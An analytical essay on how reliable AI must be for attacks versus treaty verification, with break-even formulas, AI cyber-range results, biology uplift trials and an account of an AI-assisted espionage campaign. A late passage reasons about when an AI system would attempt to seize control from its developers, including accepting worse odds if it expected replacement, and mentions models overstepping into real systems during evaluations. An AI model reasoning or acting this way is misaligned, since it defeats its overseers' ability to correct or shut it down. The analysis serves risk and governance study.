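# How reliable AI must be to cause harm and to support agreements between rivals

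## The argument and the meaning of reliability

The reliability of an AI system is, roughly, how dependably it does what its user wants. Its required reliability for a given purpose is the success rate below which a rational user would not use it, or rely on it, for that purpose. This can be low for an attack tool, which is an AI system used to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon. It can be much higher for a verifier, which checks whether a party is keeping an agreement, or for a broker, which is an AI system that helps parties reach or settle one. If AI improves gradually, this difference affects which of these uses becomes practical first.

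An intrusion tool that gets into a computer network once in fifty attempts is too unreliable for most purposes, but it can still be useful to an attacker who can run it cheaply against many targets. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one break-in across fifty targets and a 98% chance across 200. The failed attempts use some computing time and may carry some risk of exposure.

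An AI treaty inspector might reach the wrong conclusion once in fifty inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). If every activity ended in a verdict and one in fifty were wrong, the agency would make about 60 mistakes a year. Some would be missed violations, and others would be false alarms, any of which could start a diplomatic crisis. So the intrusion tool may be usable even though it works only 2% of the time, while an inspector that is right 98% of the time may not be.

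### The argument step by step

1. Some catastrophic uses of AI pay even at low success rates.
2. Adversaries can rely on an AI system in their dealings with each other only if its success rate is high.
3. AI systems reach a low success rate on a task before they reach a high one.
4. So, other things equal, AI becomes useful for coordination between adversaries later than it becomes useful for those attacks.

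No published text seems to make this whole argument, which is assembled here from several sources. Writers on computer security have worked out the part about attacks, but they compare attackers with network defenders, who have no treaty to check. Writers on coordination have described what a verifier or broker would need, mostly without comparing it to what an attacker needs.

A personal essay on computer security, *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, comes closest to stating the full argument. It starts from the premise that attackers can be wrong often and still succeed, while defenders cannot. An attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a fraudulent message, throw away nineteen and send the best. A defender who builds the same model into a company's security system gets false alarms, missed incidents and, if the model can act by itself, outages. *Frontier AI's Impact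 on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an academic survey, draws the same contrast and adds that attackers can adopt technology while it is still immature, because they can easily rerun or adjust a failed attack. Defenders need extra checks before they can trust it.

A real case supports the first premise. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it sometimes invented login credentials or presented public information as secret. These mistakes did not make the campaign pointless, but similar mistakes in a defender's incident reports would have sent analysts to investigate events that never happened. The premise has limits. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that a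 failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless it alerts the defender and reveals the attacker's techniques. An intruder who has to stay inside a network may also need to succeed again after each discovery. However, the argument only requires the premise to hold for some attacks.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from arms control. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the two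 sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Doubts about detection helped to prevent the wider ban, which supports the premise. But the episode also qualifies the premise, because governments had some choice over the reliability they required, and falling short of it led to a narrower treaty.

The third premise is almost trivially true for any single task, because a success rate that climbs gradually will pass 2% before it passes 98%. But breaking into a network and checking a treaty are different tasks. AI could reach 98% at counting the chips in a data centre while still failing at every serious intrusion, and then coordination would come first. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "other things equal", which is probably the weakest part of the argument.

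Other things may not be equal, and the difference may favour the attacker. One working exploit proves that a weakness exists, but no number of examples can prove to a defender that nothing has got through. Saghir (2026) argues in *The verification asymmetry* that this difference carries over into training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the outputs that succeed. An exploit works or fails at once, so training can reward it accurately. A correct "all clear" looks the same as a missed attack until the damage is discovered, sometimes months later. The same problem arises when a treaty verifier reports compliance.

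Saghir also describes the usual engineering answer, which is to replace the unlimited claim with a limited one. Engineers can prove that a bridge withstands a stated load, though not that it will never fail. Treaty drafters can similarly write rules about things that inspectors can count.

Some evidence also counts against a general attacker's advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers such evidence from hacking contests in which AI agents faced live opponents and had to keep their own services running, but only for that setting. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* allows that the advantage may gradually shift towards defenders in the long run. It is doubtful how far either finding applies to treaties, because a network's defender owns the sensors and logs, whereas a treaty verifier sees largely what the inspected party lets it see.

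### Why the order matters

A delay in useful systems might matter even if they arrive anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain why in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. When AI is advancing quickly, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in capability. A small speed-up can therefore change which arrives first, a capability that creates a risk or the one that reduces it. For instance, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA is much more useful if it is running before AI can help someone make a pandemic virus than if it starts a year afterwards.

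They think the most obviously profitable applications may be sped up by only a few weeks or months, while tools that the market neglects could be sped up by many months or even years. This would involve collecting training data for the task, building tests that developers can aim at, directing computing power towards it, and preparing institutions to adopt the result. A single developer or funder can generally do these things alone, while holding back a dangerous capability may take consensus. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* applies the same reasoning to AI's wider effects on society. The order in which those effects arrive may be malleable, and building infrastructure for coordination early would leave people better placed to deal with superintelligent AI later.

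How useful this advice is depends on the size of the gap. A six-month head start more than offsets a three-month delay but does little about a five-year one.

### The coordinating uses

The literature on coordination describes five uses of AI: verification, confidential monitoring, negotiation, mediation and arbitration. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a state showing that its civilian computers are doing civilian work. Confidential monitoring is verification in which the checker may read secret material but may disclose only its findings. In a design from Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, two organisations agree on a list of questions, and an AI auditor reads one side's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It reports its answers to both sides,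 along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. Its servers keep none of the data afterwards. In negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns what that side wants, and the delegates bargain through a neutral system that can receive private positions without passing them on. A mediator interviews the participants, works out where they agree and redrafts a proposal until everyone can accept it. An arbitrator hears evidence from both sides of a dispute and decides it, and in some designs can also release money from escrow.

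The second premise applies more strongly to some of the five than to others. Forethought considers AI mediation fairly feasible already, and a poor draft does limited damage when the participants can reject it. The premise applies most strongly to confidential monitoring, because the really useful versions "may need very high reliability of certain types". The technical requirements are substantially higher when an institution is manipulating the data it hands over. Arbitration raises a separate problem, since people will not accept binding rulings from a system when the stakes are meaningful until they believe it is impartial.

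Parts of this approach already work where the stakes are lower. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run a demonstration in which the parties inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks the approach could operate at scale now for commercial models. It depends on hardware that can keep a computation secret, but that hardware was not designed to resist a great power, and Harack would not assume it could protect state secrets.

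### Reliability as distinct from capability

A success rate is a useful summary, but it leaves out much about how a system behaves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The right-hand column below applies each dimension to a treaty verifier.

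| Dimension | Meaning | A lapse in a treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions | Two runs on the same site records give opposite verdicts |
| Robustness | Performance holds up, or declines gently, when conditions change | The verdict flips because a state sends its records in a new format |
| Predictability | The system's stated confidence matches how often it is right | It is 95% confident of compliance in cases where it is right 70% of the time |
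| Safety | The harm stays limited when the system does fail | One misread sensor triggers an automatic sanction |

All four are distinct from capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits. Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it in would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

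Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why no single dimension is enough. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the system solves it half the time. An intrusion tool with a 2% chance of success against every target therefore gets the same score, 0.92, as an inspector with a 98% chance of success at every site.

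The consistency measure does, however, distinguish between two inspectors with the same average. Suppose one has a 2% chance of error at every site, while the other is always right at forty-nine sites and always wrong at the fiftieth, which gives it a perfect consistency score of 1. The second inspector's detection probability (the chance that it reports a breach) would be 98% against a government that chose a site for its secret programme at random, but zero against one that knew about the fiftieth site and put the programme there.

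These four dimensions have a serious limitation for treaties because Rabanser and colleagues confine their definition to natural variation and incidental faults. They do not evaluate deliberate attack, which a treaty verifier has to withstand. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could show its adversaries that its AI would not threaten their existence, warns that adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs crafted to fool the system, could remain a problem even if AI became much more capable and researchers made progress on alignment.

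An older engineering definition of reliability can account for an adversary. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, documented evidence and a specification of the operating conditions, including adversarial ones. The paper also adds two dimensions to the four. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. Rival states would probably care about governability as much as accuracy, since neither has much reason to trust an instrument it cannot examine.

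### One success or an unbroken run

Researchers who run an AI system several times on the same task can report the result in two ways. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A system that succeeds on 90% of tries will succeed at least once in five tries 99.999% of the time, but it will succeed on all five only 59% of the time. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs a single way in, and the second to a government that acts on every report from its verifier. Rabanser and colleagues found the same gap in practice, where agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as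 an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

The figures are further apart in the two opening cases. The intrusion tool, which succeeds in 2% of attempts, needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one break-in. An inspector making 3,000 verdicts a year could err no more than about once in 4,300 verdicts to have an even chance of a year without a mistake. A treaty doesn't have to set a standard that strict, because agreements can survive some errors.

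Both formulas assume independent tries, but real failures often share a cause. If the target has already repaired the one flaw that an intrusion tool can exploit, the fiftieth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several attempts or checks fail for the same reason. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components are independent.

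The same caution applies to a verifier that uses several checks to catch one violation. The verifier then needs only one success, as an attacker usually does. Three independent checks that each miss a tenth of violations would together miss one in a thousand, but three copies of the same model that tend to miss the same violations could together miss nearly one in ten.

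## Which attacks pay even when most attempts fail

An attacker who can keep trying cares more about succeeding once than about how often attempts succeed. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a tool works 2% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100) and can expect two on average. For a small success rate *p*, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, so a tool that works once in 500 tries needs about 1,500. By this formula, any success rate above zero is high enough given enough attempts, so a tool is too unreliable to use only when the attacker loses too much from its failures.

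### The break-even rule

Suppose that a success is worth *B* to the attacker, that every attempt costs *c* whether or not it works, and that a failure brings a further loss *L*. The loss might be an arrest, a retaliatory strike or a technique that defenders now recognise. The expected profit from one attempt is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

and it is positive when

*p* > (*L* + *c*)/(*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the attacker's required reliability. With *B* at 100 and *c* at 1, it depends on the loss as follows.

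| Loss from a failure (*L*) | Success rate at which an attempt breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 300 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A tool that succeeds 2% of the time is worth using only if each failure loses the attacker no more than about 1% of what a success would bring. If each failure loses a tenth of that gain, the tool has to succeed at least 10% of the time.

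The values in the rule are the attacker's own. Someone who wants the result badly enough will accept a low chance of success even when failure would bring a heavy loss. If *B* is 10,000 and *L* stays at 300, the threshold drops from 75% to 3%. Someone who does not fear prison or death may set *L* near zero where most people would set it very high.

The rule treats each attempt as a separate bet, although a failure can end the whole series. Suppose each failure has a probability *d* of putting the attacker out of action. An attacker who carries on until either that or a success happens will eventually succeed with probability

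*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If attackers are caught after 1% of their failures, a tool that succeeds on 2% of attempts gives its user a 67% chance of eventual success. That chance falls to 17% if they are caught after 10% of their failures, and to 4% if they are caught after half. A government that cannot prevent the occasional success may still be able to protect itself by catching people who fail.

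### What keeps failure cheap

Attacks by computer are cheap to repeat and have been getting cheaper. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower costs largely to hacking software that attackers combine with cheap open models or with commercial ones bought from illegal resellers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which fits the break-even rule, since a lower *c* makes an old weakness worth trying against more targets. The evidence is recent, and in September Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of software patches.

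Failure also matters less when an attacker has many possible targets. A criminal who wants money from any company can try another after a failure, and the next company usually doesn't know about the earlier attempt. If companies share reports of attempted break-ins, a failure against one can stop the same technique from working against the others.

Anonymity keeps *L* low because an unidentified attacker escapes punishment. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs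 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July. An attacker who fears losing an account therefore has to wait about half a year for an open-weight model that matches the best closed ones.

Checking results is also easier for attackers, because a successful break-in is obvious at once. Suppose that, on average, a tool reports five successes in every 50 attempts and only one of the five is real. Its user has to test only those five, and the false ones fail immediately.

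### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its full account of the spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, shows how these conditions worked in practice. The state-sponsored group targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the group got into a tenth to a sixth of its targets. It evidently thought the campaign was worth running at that success rate.

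People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated or invented some of its findings, so the operators also had to validate everything it reported, but this took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic still regards the fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

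Some of these errors were easier to catch than others. An invented password fails when somebody tries it, but it takes a reader who knows the subject to recognize that a document the model presents as secret is actually public. Attackers can therefore tell more easily whether they have succeeded when they are trying to break into a system than when they are trying to learn something valuable.

An attacker who rarely succeeds has to keep trying, which makes the attacker easier to notice, and this campaign's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the following ten days Anthropic closed the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group lost access to one company's model and the secrecy of its methods, which a state-sponsored group can probably absorb. However, Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and a detected campaign is a poor guide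 to the success rate of undetected ones.

### Results on simulated networks

Controlled tests give cleaner numbers. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an AI agent has to attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps in nine groups, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. The spring 2026 results for that range and a second one, Cooling Tower, come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a much harder range, where AISI deliberately left no way in. The counts for a range called Doing Life come from a report by the news site AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

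| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
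| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an infrastructure fault cut it short. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 also tried Zero Energy, but neither finished it.

A 30% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry, because ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one complete attack. The two Astra models did not need retries on Zero Energy. AISI first saw a model finish The Last Ones in April 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was finishing a harder range every time. So for this kind of attack, the period when AI was useful only to attackers who could tolerate failure may have lasted less than a year.

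The attempts were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt cost $168 and failure cost nothing more, even a tool with a 2% success rate would be profitable on average if each success earned more than $8,400. Attackers can also raise their success rate to some extent by spending more. AISI gave its agents up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the earlier ranges and thinks more would have helped.

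These numbers probably overstate how well the models would do against real companies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on Zero Energy, notes that the institute disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated defences but no security team watching, so the test did not measure how often a real attacker would get caught.

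That omission leaves *L* unknown, and the one available measurement suggests it may not be falling. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If AI keeps getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, defenders who respond quickly could still impose large losses on attackers who fail.

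### When trying again does not help

All the arithmetic so far assumes that attempts are independent, but common-cause failures can make retries much less useful. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrate this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent attempting software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a length at which the agent succeeds about half the time. The agent always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

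Suppose it solves a task in that last group half the time. One try at a task picked at random then succeeds 50% of the time. After ten tries the chance is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 67%

If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. Almost all the benefit of retrying comes in the first few attempts, and the tasks left after that are ones the agent cannot do.

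However, "never" may be too strong. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all six times in 89% of cases, so six runs can't distinguish a hopeless task from one that an attacker could solve in a few hundred tries. The split therefore shows that ten attempts help much less than the simple formula predicts, but we can infer little from it about a thousand attempts.

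An attacker can also change something between attempts. When AISI capped the number of tokens that GPT-5.5 could use, the model solved five of the six longest tasks in one set of cyber tests on every try but fell short on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. The failures had a common cause that a larger token budget removed. In other cases, switching models or getting a hint from a person might do the same.

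Many attackers do not need to break into any particular target. Suppose a tool always works against 2% of networks and never against the rest. Attacking one randomly chosen network a hundred times gives a 2% chance of getting in, while attacking a hundred randomly chosen networks once each gives an 87% chance of getting into at least one, the same as if every attempt were independent. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, is therefore a reasonable guide for a criminal who will rob anyone, but not for a spy who wants one ministry's files.

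Attacks on many targets can still fail for the same reason, for example when a software maker fixes the flaw that an attacker was using everywhere. Until then, the shared flaw helps the attacker, since an exploit that works on one machine will probably work on thousands of others with the same software.

### Attacks that have to work the first time

Some attacks allow only one attempt. One example is a disarming first strike, which targets another state's nuclear forces to leave that state unable to retaliate. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

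The attacker also cannot assume that its failures will be independent. If one submarine escapes because of a weakness in the tracking system, others of the same class may escape too. The attacker has to decide whether its list of targets is complete before it strikes, so it cannot find out by trying. A treaty inspector who has to rule out a hidden facility faces a similar problem. If the attacker is wrong, it faces nuclear retaliation, a loss that belongs in the bottom row of the break-even table or below it.

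Even so, the threshold for a first strike is not fixed by technology. The break-even rule assumed that an attacker who holds back loses nothing. If holding back has an expected loss *A*, an attempt is the better choice when

*p* > (*L* + *c* − *A*)/(*B* + *L*)

With *B* at 100, *c* at 1 and *L* at 300, a leader who feels safe needs about a 75% chance of success to justify attacking. A leader who expects to lose 200 by waiting, perhaps because the other side seems about to strike, needs only about 25%. A crisis could therefore make an unreliable weapon worth using even if its reliability hasn't improved.

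The same reasoning applies to an AI system that tries to take control from the people who run it. If it tried openly and failed, its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it, and tighten the safeguards on its successors. Running many copies would not give it many independent chances, because exposing one copy would make people suspicious of all of them. A system that weighed its odds would therefore have reason to wait until it was very likely to win. But if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a system that had different goals, it would have less to lose from a failed attempt and might accept much worse odds.

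An AI system preparing a bid for power might be able to retry failed steps even if it could not retry the bid itself. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents fell far short of a bid for power, but they suggest that an AI system could overstep its limits in small ways many times if the people in charge failed to notice or respond.

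### Biological attacks

A biological attack is harder to classify because it has many steps that depend on one another. If each of five steps works 70% of the time and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole sequence works 17% of the time. At 50% per step it works 3% of the time.

AI agents complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones because an agent on a computer network can usually see at once that a step has failed and try it again. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each try would finish all 32 steps about once in four billion attempts if it had one try at each step, and 97% of the time if it had ten independent tries at each. Laboratory work gives much less opportunity to retry, because an experiment can take days or weeks to repeat and uses up materials, and a mistake may not show until several steps later.

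The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group whose biological attacks kept failing. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, with ample money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, describes repeated releases of what the cult took to be botulinum toxin or anthrax. These releases caused no known deaths. In at least one anthrax release, in Tokyo in 1993, the cult spread a harmless vaccine strain, so repeating the attack with that strain would also have failed.

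Aum had more success with nerve gas, which killed at least seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its failure to kill anyone with a biological weapon is therefore only limited comfort, because the group kept trying for about five years before the police shut it down and in that time found another weapon that worked. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many of the chambers are empty but some are loaded.

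AI might help such a group by making each step more likely to work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology workflow. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the workflow. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

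An improvement of that size could matter a great deal over a long sequence. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold gain, makes completing all five more than five times as likely. The trial found no sign of such a gain in completed workflows, but it had only nine completions in total and could easily have missed an effect.

Novices with AI did far better in a second experiment, which involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI in 2025 seems to have been good at supplying knowledge but not yet able to make up for a lack of practical skill. Developers have since released much stronger models, so AI could probably help novices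 more now than it did in the laboratory trial.

A 5% chance of success would discourage most individual plotters, but it would be serious if hundreds of people tried, because a contagious pathogen might have to get out only once. However, the volunteers worked lawfully in a laboratory that the researchers provided, and the trial covered only part of what an attack would take. Real plotters would also have to manage the rest, and each failure would give the authorities another chance to find them.

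### The catastrophes that fit

Attacks on computer networks fit the argument best, but a single break-in is rarely a catastrophe. To do catastrophic damage, an attacker would probably have to disable many systems at once, which again requires reliability. An intruder could break into ten power companies one at a time, retrying as often as necessary, and then wait. If each foothold had a 90% chance of going unnoticed until the day of the attack, the intruder would have access to all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that needed only a few of the ten, or that used one flaw in software they all shared, would require much less reliability.

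| Attack | Can the attacker try again? | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or spying across many networks | Yes, cheaply | Low |
| Sabotage of many chosen systems at once | Yes while gaining access, no on the day | Low for each break-in, often high for the whole |
| Biological attack by a small group | Slowly, and only while nobody notices | High at each step, but a low overall rate may be enough if many groups try |
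| Open bid for power by an AI system | Probably not | High, unless waiting is costly |
| Disarming first strike | No | Very high, unless the attacker expects to be struck first |

The premise that some catastrophic uses of AI are worth attempting even at low success rates therefore rests mainly on contagious pathogens and on flaws shared by many important computer systems. In both cases, one success can spread without further effort by the attacker. A disarming strike or an AI system's open attempt to seize power ordinarily has to be about as reliable as treaty verification, so there is no general reason to expect AI to make either one practical before it makes verification practical.

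## How many errors a treaty verifier can make

A treaty verifier can miss a violation or report one that did not happen. Missed violations make cheating safer and leave the other side exposed, while false alarms lead governments to accuse partners that have complied. How many errors of each kind are acceptable depends on what the parties stand to gain and lose, so no single accuracy figure is enough to judge whether a verifier is good enough.

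### Deterring a violation

Suppose a state would gain *G* from a violation that the verifier missed and would lose *S* if the verifier reported it. The loss might come from sanctions, or from rivals building up their own forces in response. If the detection probability is *d*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*. Complying is at least as good when

*d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *S*)

A verifier therefore needs a detection probability of 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

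This is the same break-even rule that applies to attackers, with the cheating state as the attacker. Its attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *d*, so even a mediocre verifier can deter it if the penalty is heavy enough.

Violations that take several steps are harder to hide. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the example of a state with a 90% chance of hiding one nuclear test. The state would have an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three. By the same arithmetic, it would have a 35% chance of hiding ten. This assumes that the tests are independent, but a state that had found one good hiding place could use it every time.

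Detection deters violations only if a penalty follows. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique of arms control, argued that the prospect of detection had not stopped the Soviet Union from developing the SS-25 missile or installing a missile-tracking radar. The United States knew about both, so a low chance of detection was evidently not the problem. If Soviet leaders expected to lose very little when the violations were discovered, *S* was close to zero, and even a perfect verifier would not have deterred them.

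### Relying on an agreement

A state deciding whether to sign a treaty has a different calculation to make. Suppose it would gain *C* from the agreement, thinks the other side will cheat with probability *q*, and would lose *V* from a violation that its verifier missed. It should accept when

*q*(1 − *d*)*V* < *C*

If a country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will cheat, and that a missed violation would harm it 100 times as much as the agreement benefits it, it needs a more than 90% chance of detecting a violation. This threshold is very different under other assumptions.

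| Chance that the other side cheats (*q*) | Loss from a missed violation (*V*) | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100*C* | 0% |
| 10% | 10*C* | 0% |
| 10% | 100*C* | 90% |
| 50% | 100*C* | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000*C* | 99% |

How reliable a verifier must be depends heavily on how much the parties distrust each other. The chance of cheating, *q*, also depends on the verifier, because a higher chance of detection deters some violations. If a state knew what its rival would gain by cheating and lose if caught, it could choose a verifier just good enough to deter cheating, and *q* would fall to zero. Governments rarely know this about each other, so some fear of cheating remains even when the verifier is good.

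*V* is easy to exaggerate. Without a treaty, the rival could do openly what it would have to hide under one. *V* should therefore include only the extra harm a state suffers because it signed, such as the harm from holding back its own programme while its rival cheated.

### False alarms

Violations are usually rare, so even a verifier that seldom accuses an innocent party can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that 0.1% of sites are in violation, and that a verifier detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm at 1% of compliant sites. Out of 100,000 sites, it would correctly flag 95 and falsely flag 999, so about 91% of its accusations would be false.

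| | Violating sites | Compliant sites | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites checked | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Alarms after one check | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Alarms after a second, independent check | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If governments acted on every first alarm, they would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. A government that knows it has complied would probably conclude that the verifier is biased or that its rival is inventing charges. A real violator could point to the earlier mistakes and deny the violation. After enough false alarms, the accusers might stop responding to new ones, which would lower *S* and weaken deterrence.

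How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *H* be the benefit of acting on a real alarm and *K* the harm from acting on a false one. If a share *b* of sites violate and the verifier's false-alarm rate is *f*, acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average when

*f* < *d* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *H*/*K*

With the numbers above, if acting on a false alarm does as much harm as acting on a real one does good (*H* = *K*), the false-alarm rate must be below 0.095%, or about one in 1,050 compliant sites. If the good is ten times the harm, a rate of 0.95% is low enough.

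A follow-up inspection helps because it is a much milder response than sanctions. Its *K* is small, so a 1% false-alarm rate may be tolerable at that stage, and the governments can save their serious responses for alarms that survive the second check. In this example, however, overall detection falls from 95% to 90%, and 999 innocent sites are inspected. Those inspections are a serious drawback between rivals, because each one may expose secrets and a government may suspect that the other side wanted the alarm as a pretext for spying.

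False alarms also reduce the reward for complying. If a compliant state faces the same penalty *S* with probability *f*, the deterrence threshold rises to

*d* ≥ (*G* + *fS*)/(*G* + *S*)

When *G* equals *S*, a 1% chance of false punishment raises the threshold only from 50% to 50.5%, but a 20% chance raises it to 60%. A verifier that accused compliant states as often as violators would deter nobody.

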